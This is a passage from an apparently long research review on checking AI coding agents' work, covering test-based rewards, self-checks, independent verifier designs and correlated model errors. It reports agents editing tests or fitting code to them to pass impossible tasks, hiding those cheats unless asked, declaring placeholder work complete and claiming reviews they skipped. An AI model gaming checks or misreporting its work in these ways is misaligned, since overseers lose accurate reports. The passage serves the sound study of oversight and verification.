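The workflow ends the agent's task when the tests pass, which is why Sion and April treat tests as a reward. If the agent can also edit the tests, it can make any program pass.

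The main measurement comes from *ImpossibleBench*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks in realistic repositories, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only was a reasonable compromise, although some cheating continued. Letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% on another set, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

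Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the short problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Adding a sentence that told Sonnet not to fit its code to the tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to one. Adding "This session is recorded." instead cut it to six.

These rates do not describe ordinary work, because an agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. Sion and April studied an agent on feasible tasks with precise specifications and saw no test gaming. The agent's programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. The incentive argument is therefore strongest when the agent cannot complete the task honestly.

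Ghosh's other result gives some reason to ask the producer for an assessment and to count any problem it admits against the work. After each of 55 cheats, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed and why, and every report admitted the cheat. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the cheat in any of their 52 cases. The shop's colleague would want to know that a repair handles only the one payment in the test. But the request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, and these agents lost nothing by answering honestly. If developers trained agents to get past a reviewer who rejects work after an admission, admissions might well become rarer.

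A separate reviewer can have the same incentive. Sion and April require that the verifier's goal not depend on the builder's success, because a verifier that is rewarded when the pipeline passes has the same reason to be lenient. The exclusion rule would not prevent this, because it is based only on who produced the work.

### A report that repeats its own assumptions

Even an unbiased, honest agent can be wrong about its own work. In the earlier example, the agent assumed that two payments of the same amount by the same customer must be a retry. It wrote the code on that assumption and would naturally write a test on the same assumption, checking that the second of two identical purchases fails. The test would pass only because it contains the same mistake as the code, and the agent would sincerely report that the repair works.

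Bayes' rule shows how much such a pass is worth:

> odds that the work is correct after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) ÷ P(pass | wrong)

If correct work passes 90% of the time and wrong work passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by nine. If wrong work passes nearly as often as correct work, the multiplier is close to one, and a pass is almost no evidence that the work is correct.

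*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers to estimate this multiplier. Ten coding agents built software features in two to ten stages, with no outside feedback on whether earlier stages had worked. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour after each stage, and 50.4% of stages passed them. Among stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agent's own tests multiplied the odds of success by about 1.1. Stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time.

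The agents were especially poor at noticing their own earlier mistakes. After a failed stage, they did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. When their own tests then passed, the new work passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. Agents dismissed 87.5% of test failures as unrelated or already present, but they had run the same test on the original code in only 7.2% of those cases. Even when the agents' tests covered every requirement, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues note that a test can target the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result.

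*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates the effect of a model choosing its own test inputs from the effect of it supplying the expected answers. When a model chose the inputs but a correct reference program supplied the answers, the model's code scored up to 5% better than on the real tests. When the model supplied the answers too, the gap was up to 40%. Most of the false reassurance therefore seems to come from wrong expected answers that match the wrong code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found the same pattern in an agent that writes tests as it works. Most of the failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the held-out ones.

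Self-written tests can also reject good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone, then ran each model's tests on a correct human-written program and on incorrect programs written by the same model. The table shows the results converted to miss rates and false-alarm rates.

| Model | False-alarm rate (correct human program rejected) | Miss rate (model's own wrong program accepted) |
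|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 17% |

Tests written by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 rejected a human's correct program more often than the model's own wrong ones. For both models, the two rates add up to more than 100%, which is the total a check would get by passing or failing programs at random. Shared assumptions between a model's tests and its programs would produce this pattern, but the evidence is rough because wrong programs were available for only 7 to 20 code repositories per model, and between 11% and 24% of the test suites did not run.

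*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a larger project in which agents rebuilt existing tools such as make, which compiles software from its source files. All of the agents' tests passed, yet the new version of make could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Building real software exposed missing features that took about another week to fix. In some cases, an agent had declared a feature complete after writing only a placeholder.

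An agent's tests can be unreliable even when its code is correct. In the study by Sion and April, the builder wrote correct programs throughout, so the researchers planted 46 faults to see which tests would catch them. The builder's tests caught 85.1%, and those of a verifier on the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%, though there was no difference between the two on 34 of the 46 faults. One fault, in a shop's code, involved the key that identifies a repeated payment request. The builder had correctly tied the key to the user but never tested this, so its tests missed a planted change that tied the key to the login session instead. If someone made that change later, the builder's tests would still pass and some customers might pay twice.

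There is also evidence that producers are not especially blind to their own errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) had several models repair code after a software library changed, and used each model's tests to check every model's repairs. Tests by the model that made the repair let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs, and tests by other models let through 18.7%. A model that misread the release notes did tend to write tests that agreed with its misreading, but the test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence. The information argument therefore doesn't show that every outside checker is better than the producer, and a weak one may be worse.

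### Self-checks for revision

Self-checking is still useful. It takes little extra work because the agent already has the code open, and running a program gives real information even if the agent wrote the test. *Coding Triangle* found that models' own tests caught some of their errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages but repaired it in 34 of them. The builder that produced correct programs in all 15 runs also wrote and ran its own tests as it worked, though the study can't show how much those tests helped.

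The case for self-checking is weaker when a model only rereads its work without running anything. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), lists comparisons in which self-correction without outside feedback had mixed and often negative effects, while external checks or stronger feedback improved the results every time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over several rounds of self-correction, models flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, and broke more answers than they fixed. Limiting the number of rounds seems sensible.

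An agent's assessment also depends on how the check is framed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate how likely patches by another agent on the same model were to work. The average estimates were between 61% and 77%, while the true success rates were between 22% and 35%. The models were also overconfident about other models' patches, so favouritism did not explain the gap. When the agents were asked to look for bugs instead of confirming that the patch was correct, the share of failing patches they confidently endorsed fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost. An agent could use the same instruction to check its own draft before handing it over.

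A reviewer can still catch a bug that an agent misses while revising its own work, but if the agent's verdict counts as acceptance, the bug goes live. A self-check that catches a third of the bugs is well worth running before a review, but as the only review it lets two thirds of them through.

Passing tests also stop being evidence if the agent keeps changing the repair until they pass. Every repair it hands over, right or wrong, then comes with passing tests. The probability of a pass is one in both cases, so by Bayes' rule the reviewer learns nothing from it about whether the repair is correct, even if the tests led to many improvements along the way.

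In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured the gain from a verifier as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 63% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gain is three percentage points. Models gained least from verifying their own answers, and the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their answers. Qwen3 showed signs of checking itself in 96% of its answers and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from a separate check.

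A self-check can also help decide which work needs more attention. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that on one set of science questions, a model's check of its own answer was a better guide to which answers to withhold than the average probability the model had assigned to its words. The advantage shrank against a stronger baseline, and on other questions the results varied with the model and the prompt. An operator could still use self-checks this way after testing them on the task. In the shop, a repair with a low score could go to a more experienced colleague, while one with a high score would still get the required review.

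## How an independent verifier examines finished work

Discarding the producer's verdict helps only if a better one replaces it. A better verdict should not be hard to reach on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on the benchmark and found that the agents checked almost every solution they completed. These checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed them were correct.

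A second model's verdict is not enough by itself. According to *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a verifier also needs a fixed statement of what evidence counts, proof from outside the model, a permanent record of failed attempts, and the authority to block acceptance. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that takes finished work and returns a certificate listing the claims, the checks each claim needs, the evidence from those checks, and a verdict.

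### Six roles and one program

The system starts from the task description, the producer's final answer, a record of its tool calls, and the workspace it left behind. It can also use a snapshot of the workspace from before the producer started. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, calls a language model in six roles. Each call starts with no memory of the others, and the roles exchange only structured forms that the orchestrator has checked for format.

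| Role | What it does | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Turns the finished work into a graph of claims | Read and search files |
| Obligation compiler | Turns each claim into required checks | Read and search files, but none when it compiles the final contract |
| Decomposition critic | Looks for checks that are too weak or too strict | Read and search files |
| Oracle | Proposes procedures for each check | Read and search files, search the web |
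| Executor | Runs the procedure and stores the evidence | Run commands, read, write and search files |
| Judger | Audits whether the evidence is sufficient and the check was faithful | Run commands, read and search files |

None of these roles can award a pass. The orchestrator alone computes verdicts, using fixed rules, from what the roles return.

The roles also receive different information. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence what counts as a claim. An experiment in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this is useful. Four model judges had tools to inspect an agent's work, but were also given one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Adding that sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges gave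 in, they had usually investigated and stated the right conclusion before reversing it to agree with the supposed expert.

Telling one of the judges to distrust earlier reviews cut these harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the note then corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Withholding earlier verdicts altogether has a similar drawback, because about a third of the corrections came from better investigation.

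The judger can't be isolated in this way because its job is to audit the executor's result. But it can run commands itself and order up to three repeats of a check, so it doesn't have to rely on the executor's description. This precaution is sensible given a study, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

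### A contract compiled without the producer

The claim graph contains records of what happened, such as "the test command printed '12 passed'". The system generates these records mechanically and ties each one to a fingerprint of the tool call. The extractor adds the steps of the producer's argument, such as "the new code recognizes a repeated request". The graph ends with the claim that the delivered work does what the task required.

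Checks on the producer's argument may draw on the record and the workspace. For the final claim, the compiler receives only the task description and data about the environment before the work began. It doesn't get the claim graph, the record, the final answer or the finished workspace, because these might lead it to adopt the producer's version of the goal. For example, if the shop's agent reported that all the provided tests pass, the compiler might require only that, when the shop wanted customers to stop being charged twice.

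A verifier needs the data from before the work because the same instruction can require different results in different circumstances. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, tested this with a task to assign a garden plot to someone while preserving the plot's status. When the researchers changed the original status from "Active" to "Dormant", one generated checking program still required "Active". It therefore rejected work that correctly left the status alone and accepted work that wrongly changed it to "Active".

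Some direct evidence supports writing checks before reading the solution. In the study by Sion and April, the verifier wrote one set of tests from the specification, froze it, and then wrote a second set after reading the code. Over five runs with each of the 46 planted faults, both sets caught the fault in 186 cases, only the first in 27, and only the second in 7. Working from the specification also exposed ambiguities, and the verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of runs.

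A checker written without the solution can also be too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates a checking program from the task and the starting state before anyone attempts the task. Its programs agreed with official verdicts better than those from seven general-purpose agent setups on all four benchmarks where the work could be run. But on a later version of Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In one case, programs from two other setups contained a guess at the exact answer and rejected the reference solution because it didn't match.

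In Agent-as-a-Verifier, the critic looks for cases where every check passes but the task has failed, or where the task has succeeded but a check fails. Suppose the shop's contract required only that resending a payment leave one transaction. That would be too weak, because a service that refused every customer's second payment would pass. A contract that required the code to compare order numbers would be too strict, because another method might work just as well. The compiler can repair the contract after each objection, but if an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

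The critic and the compiler may miss rules that the task does not state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund, where company policy may require the agent to ask for confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. They supplied such rules in a searchable library. On a customer-service benchmark, removing the library lowered agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator using a contract like this should therefore include the relevant policies in the task description.

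### Recorded evidence and the delivered state

Each requirement in the contract has a condition, a severity ("must" or "should") and a minimum source of evidence. Recorded evidence comes from the log of the producer's tool calls. Evidence from the delivered state comes from inspecting what the producer left behind, for example by opening the database or running the repaired service. A record can show that the agent ran a command, but not that the service now works. Under the system's rules, recorded evidence can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement about the delivered state.

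Zhang and colleagues apply the same priority, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one of their cases, an ordinary generated checker accepted a customer-service run because the conversation contained a date of birth. The checker that gave priority to the database rejected the run because the database had no record of an identity check.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) measures how much the source of evidence affects a verdict. Agents had 30 seconds either to copy a file to another site or to delete it from every site. A program outside the agent's session read the state of the storage service every few seconds until the deadline, and its verdict served as the reference. The table shows how often other ways of reaching a verdict disagreed with that reference.

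| Basis for accepting | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error or service alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model that read the transcript accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, and in most of those cases it had too little evidence to decide. Checking the delivered state once worked well for copying but badly for deletion, so the timing of a check can matter as much as its source.

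### From evidence to a verdict

After the judger's review, each requirement either *holds*, is *refuted*, is *unavailable* because nobody can check it in the captured environment, or has *failed* because the check or the review did not finish. Evidence is decisive when it comes from a procedure that settles the requirement as written. Weaker evidence comes from testing a narrower condition or carefully reading the code, with the assumptions listed, and it can support a requirement but never refute it.

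The orchestrator then applies these rules to the final claim in order:

1. If a "must" requirement is refuted, the verdict is **refuted**.
2. If every requirement holds, the verdict is **verified**. It drops to **supported** if any of the evidence is weaker than decisive, and to **unverified** if all of it comes from the record.
3. If some requirements are unavailable and the rest hold, the verdict is **partial**. A violated "should" requirement counts as unavailable here.
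4. In every other case, including any failed check, the verdict is **unverified**.

For a small example, suppose the contract for the shop's repair has three requirements. Resending a payment request must leave one transaction, two separate orders for the same amount must leave two, and the changelog should mention the fix. Different findings would lead to these verdicts:

| What the checks find | Verdict |
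|---|---|
| The service blocks the customer's second, genuine order | Refuted |
| Both payment requirements hold when the executor runs the service, but the changelog has no entry | Partial |
| All three requirements hold, and the executor ran the service to check the payments | Verified |
| The service can't start in the sandbox, so the executor can only trace the code, which looks right | Supported |
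| The check on resent payments times out | Unverified |
| The only evidence is the agent's recorded output, "12 passed" | Unverified |

The agent's original repair, which identified repeats by amount and customer, would fall in the first row. The verdict is "partial" both when a changelog entry is missing and when nobody could check a payment requirement, so the shop's colleague would have to read the certificate as well to tell which it was.

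The system fails closed, so a crash or a missing answer leaves the work unverified, but it doesn't count as a refutation. Sion and April discovered after their experiment that their software could not run tests written in a certain common style and had reported them as failing. With those false failures included, the full set of checks blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Once the tests ran properly, it still did so in 8 runs, even though fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were wrong, because one bad test is enough to block a program. Under the rules above, the tests that could not run would have left the work unverified without sending the producer to look for bugs that did not exist.

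Each step in the producer's argument is only as good as the weakest step it depends on. This rule doesn't apply to the final claim, so the verifier can still confirm a correct repair even if the producer's explanation is mistaken.

### Choosing among finished runs

To test whether the certificates pick out good work, Sun and colleagues took five runs that the benchmark had already graded for each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. They replayed each run's commands to recreate its final state, and the verifier then chose the best of the five. In 50 tasks every run had passed and in three every run had failed, so the choice mattered only in the remaining 36.

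The baseline was the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a model reads the transcripts of two runs and rates each for correctness. Ordinary model judges often give both runs the same rating, as they did in 27% of comparisons on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The method reduces ties by averaging all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely one.

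| Verifier | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript scoring, same model as the certificates | 74 | 24 |
| Transcript scoring, best published setup | about 78 | about 28 |
| Certificates | 80 | 30 |

The same-model comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which doesn't expose its probabilities, so the model had to write its ratings as text and the baseline lost its main refinement. After all the comparisons, 139 of the 180 scores for the mixed tasks lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The best published setup used a different model that exposes its probabilities, and it came within about two tasks of the certificates.

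The scoring may also have favoured the certificates. A task counted as a success if a passing run was among those tied for first place, and a scale of five verdicts produces ties more easily than a continuous score. The paper's main text breaks ties by counting violated "should" requirements, while its appendix uses the share of contract requirements that the checks confirmed. The results suggest that inspecting the delivered state is better than reading the transcript, but the advantage over the best transcript scoring is small enough that a different set of tasks could erase it. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released since then, fixes 19 tasks and drops those that had become too easy, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison on that version.

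### Checking while the agent works

The same system can check claims while the producer is still working. The agent submits claims as it goes, and the verifier returns any counterexample with its next response. On two of the three benchmarks Sun and colleagues used, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue, up to three times per final claim. They counted tasks as solved according to the benchmarks' own scoring.

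| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier refuted it with a mathematical argument, and the agent then found the right answer. When it worked alone, the agent submitted the wrong value.

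Each agent attempted each task only once. If the verifier made no difference, splits at least as uneven as 16 to 6 and 11 to 3 would each still occur about 5% of the time. The three benchmarks together give 30 to 9, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

It is harder to rule out the extra work as the cause. The agent with the verifier ran much longer and had more chances to correct itself, and it was not compared with an agent given the same additional computing time. Ning and colleagues did make such a comparison. Sending the agent a neutral message twice, asking it to finish the request, led to more correct results than using either of two verifiers that could reject the work. Those verifiers told the agent only that they had rejected its work, not why. The counterexamples may therefore account for much of the gain in the later study, but showing this would require a test that gives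 both agents equal time.

### A benchmark pass that the verifier refuted

One Terminal-Bench task requires a program that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and its eigenvector v faster than the standard NumPy library. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, so Av must equal λv, and the task description includes this condition. One candidate program passed the benchmark with a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it used the eigenvector (b, λ − a) whenever b was not zero.

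The formula is correct in exact arithmetic. The executor tried 4,083 matrices and found one where it breaks down on a computer, shown here with rounded numbers:

> A has rows (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and (−0.53, 0.93)

The true λ differs from a by only about 0.5, but near numbers this large, the computer can represent only values about 67 million apart. It stores λ and a as the same number, so λ − a becomes zero. After scaling, the program returns v = (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is then 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0, so the printed condition fails. NumPy's routine satisfies the condition on the same matrix, so an acceptable answer does exist.

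The benchmark missed this because both of its correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so together they tested only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generated 100 more matrices of each size but never checked the answers. The certificate stores the exact matrix and the program's output, so anyone who doubts the refutation can rerun it.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The best evidence is that a late stress test in the candidate's own record showed the same kind of failure, and the agent kept the shortcut anyway. But *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate exploitation from passes that only reveal a weak test. Its confirmed exploits include an agent that adjusted its output to match the leaked first characters of the answer. The eigenvalue program did nothing so blatant, and matrices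 with entries of 10²³ are rare. It seems safer to say that the work failed the stated requirement and that the benchmark was too weak to detect the failure.

The selection test uses the benchmark's grades as ground truth, so refuting a run that the benchmark passed can only lower the verifier's score on that test, even when the refutation is correct.

### Misses and circular evidence

Selecting runs by certificate gave the wrong result in six of the 36 mixed tasks. In two of them, the decisive checks could not run. For example, checking a task that involved outlining cells in images required an image model that the sandbox couldn't run, so every candidate was left unverified and the tie-break picked a bad one. In two others, the verifier refuted the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally. One video-processing task named three packages that the program could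 use, and the verifier rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python.

The last two misses are more worrying because the verifier gave failing work the verdict "verified". The checks compared the work with something the producer had made. In a database recovery task, the verifier compared the recovered content with the database that the agent itself had repaired, so the content would match even if the repair was wrong.

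This evidence satisfied the rules because it came from the delivered state and the contract compiler had not been given the producer's account. But the rules cover only where evidence comes from, and the producer had written the part of the delivered state that served as the answer key. Compiling the contract separately keeps the producer from choosing what the verifier checks, but the expected answer can still come from the producer's work.

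The same problem occurred in another task, where the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. One candidate got the ranking wrong. The verifier correctly required the delivered document to be the fifth most similar, but it checked this against the agent's recorded ranking, which contained the error, and so passed the work.

Sun and colleagues repeated some of the failed cases with a stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra. On the document task it returned "partial", which was better than a false pass, but it had not found the mistake. Its contract required only that the record contained a certain ranking and that the file contained the matching document. Both were true, and the verdict was "partial" only because one unrelated item was unavailable. If that item had been available and correct, the same wrong answer would have passed under the rules. The stronger model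 also repeated the false pass on the database and the objection to `sys`.

One remedy would be to extend the exclusion rule from verdicts to evidence, so that a check takes its expected answer only from data that existed before the run or from a calculation the verifier makes itself. The snapshot from before the run would let the orchestrator identify the files the producer had changed. For the database task, the verifier would have to recover the data again from the original damaged files, which is roughly as much work as the task itself. Where that is too much work, the certificate could at least label the evidence as the producer's own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly recommends that a verifier report what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is.

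### Running time and the limits on roles

Producing a certificate takes tens of minutes per run, whereas the run itself took about three minutes and cost two cents. The transcript-scoring baseline needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. When the verifier worked alongside the agent, total running time rose about tenfold. That might be acceptable for a change to payment code but would be hard to justify for a spelling correction.

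Checking the delivered state can be much cheaper when a task has a simple condition that someone can write down in advance. When Orzechowski and colleagues let their program decide whether a file copy was complete, it accepted 109 of 112 runs, some only after a retry, and marked the other three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the acceptances. This added 5% to 17% to model costs for the two models whose charges they recorded. The program checked the copied file's size but not its contents, so a corrupted file of the right length would have passed.

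Reusing a checking program can also spread the work of writing it over many runs. When Ning and colleagues changed the starting data, 82 of 96 programs written by one DeepSeek model and 79 of 96 by another still judged every test case correctly.

The separation between the six roles was weaker in practice than in the design. The system can run on two kinds of agent software. One gives each role only the tools it is supposed to use. The other, which Sun and colleagues used in their experiments, limits each role's tools only through instructions in the prompt. The operating system cut off network access for the roles that handled evidence, but a role that ignored its prompt could still have used other tools it was not meant to have. Prompt instructions guard only against accidents, since text planted by an attacker could lead a role to ignore them.

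## How independent a second agent is, and what it adds

A separate verifier makes accepted work more reliable only if it catches the mistakes that its particular producer makes. The share of all work that is wrong and still gets through is the product of two rates:

> accepted errors = producer's error rate × verifier's miss rate on those errors

Suppose that 10% of the shop's repairs are wrong. If the verifier misses 20% of the wrong ones, 2% of all repairs are wrong and go live. If shared blind spots raise the miss rate to 60%, that figure rises to 6%. False alarms also increase the share of accepted repairs that are wrong. If the verifier blocks 10% of the good repairs, that share is 2.4% at the 20% miss rate and 6.9% at the 60% miss rate.

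The error rate after a second verifier is the rate after the first, multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors that the first let through. If 10% of outputs contain errors and each verifier alone misses 20% of them, 0.4% of outputs are still wrong after both checks, provided the verifiers' misses are unrelated. If the second verifier misses 60% of what the first missed, 1.2% are still wrong.

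### Degrees of separation

The table ranks ways of separating a verifier from a producer, starting with the least independent.

| Verifier | What the separation removes | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | The conversation that produced the work, and with it most self-attribution bias | Knowledge, habits and instructions |
| Same model, different prompt or information | The producer's framing of the task | Knowledge and habits |
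| Different model, same developer | Some habits of one model | Much of the training data and methods |
| Model from a different developer | One developer's training choices | Public training data and the task description |
| Non-AI check, such as a compiler or a test written by a person | Reliance on a model's judgement | Mistakes in the specification |

The ranking is based on what the producer and verifier share, not on how good the verifier is. A compiler shares very little with the shop's coding agent, but it can't detect whether the code will charge a customer twice.

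A fresh session may help less than research on self-attribution bias suggests. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked reviewers to list the errors. A reviewer's F1 score rises when it finds planted errors and falls when it reports anything else. Opus scored 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work and 28.6% in a fresh session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Khullar and colleagues found much larger effects on approval ratings, perhaps because a reviewer has less room to be lenient when listing errors than when giving a verdict. Song also could not check the records of the Opus reviews against the raw output, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

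*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a fresh session is not enough to make a verifier independent. Six small models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers in a fresh session without knowing who had written them. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, and its odds of accepting one were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

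Jin and colleagues had a verifier solve each problem itself before seeing the proposed answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, the verifier made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model identified one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and a fresh session then looked only for that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

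In the earlier study of code repairs after library changes, however, a model's tests caught its own wrong repairs slightly more often than other models' tests did. The results may differ because running a test produces new evidence, whereas a second look at an image mostly repeats the first.

### Mistakes that models share

Using a different model should remove mistakes that come from one model's gaps in knowledge, provided that the other model has different gaps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA:

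> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. For example, two unrelated models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81% of the time, mostly because both are right. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. A κ of zero means that they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

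Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without a reference solution. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

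Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The rate was higher for models from the same developer. However, models from different developers are not necessarily independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

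Those studies used older models and multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. Newer models look less alike in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), where they checked agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other two on code and often treated optional conditions as mandatory. But the overlap figures do not adjust for chance. Two unrelated verifiers that each got 20% of items wrong would share only 11% of their combined errors, so a low overlap can still be more than chance would produce.

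Because Song planted the errors, we can calculate the rate that matters for a second verifier, which is how often it finds errors the first one missed. In the first run, a fresh session of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on those 56 and on the 94 that Opus missed.

| Errors | Number | Missed by GPT-5.4 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | 150 | 86 | 57% |
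| Found by Opus | 56 | 21 | 38% |
| Missed by Opus | 94 | 65 | 69% |

If the two reviewers' misses had been unrelated, about 54 errors would have got past both, but 65 did. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer, so the gap doesn't necessarily come from shared training. The cause hardly matters to the shop, because the errors go live either way.

The mixed pair still found 85 errors, while two fresh Opus reviews found 64. But this may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts where every review ran successfully, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no better than a fresh session of Opus. The first run was also among the more favourable. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found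 30% to 43%.

Reviewers from other developers raised some false alarms of their own. Song counted 136 in which the reviewer apparently treated a real feature or tool as nonexistent, probably because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A shop that uses a new payment library might see many of these.

Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for unrelated models, with verifiers improving accuracy more on answers from a different model family than on answers from their own. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at verifying other families' answers but worse at verifying their own.

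### What verifiers added to whole workflows

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial analysis system from Isotopes AI with more than 50 specialized agents. A planner writes acceptance criteria before any work starts, and the user approves the plan. One agent then writes code, another runs it, and critics compare the results with the criteria. Code writers cannot declare their own work complete, even if it passes automated tests. Any critic can veto the work and send it back for another attempt. The critics run on a different provider's model from the code writers.

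Of 522 customer sessions, 130 succeeded on the first attempt. The code and chart critics resolved 344 of the remaining 392, or 87.8%. A final critic, which judged the overall output, resolved 7 of the 48 still left, and users rejected the other 41, or 7.9% of all sessions.

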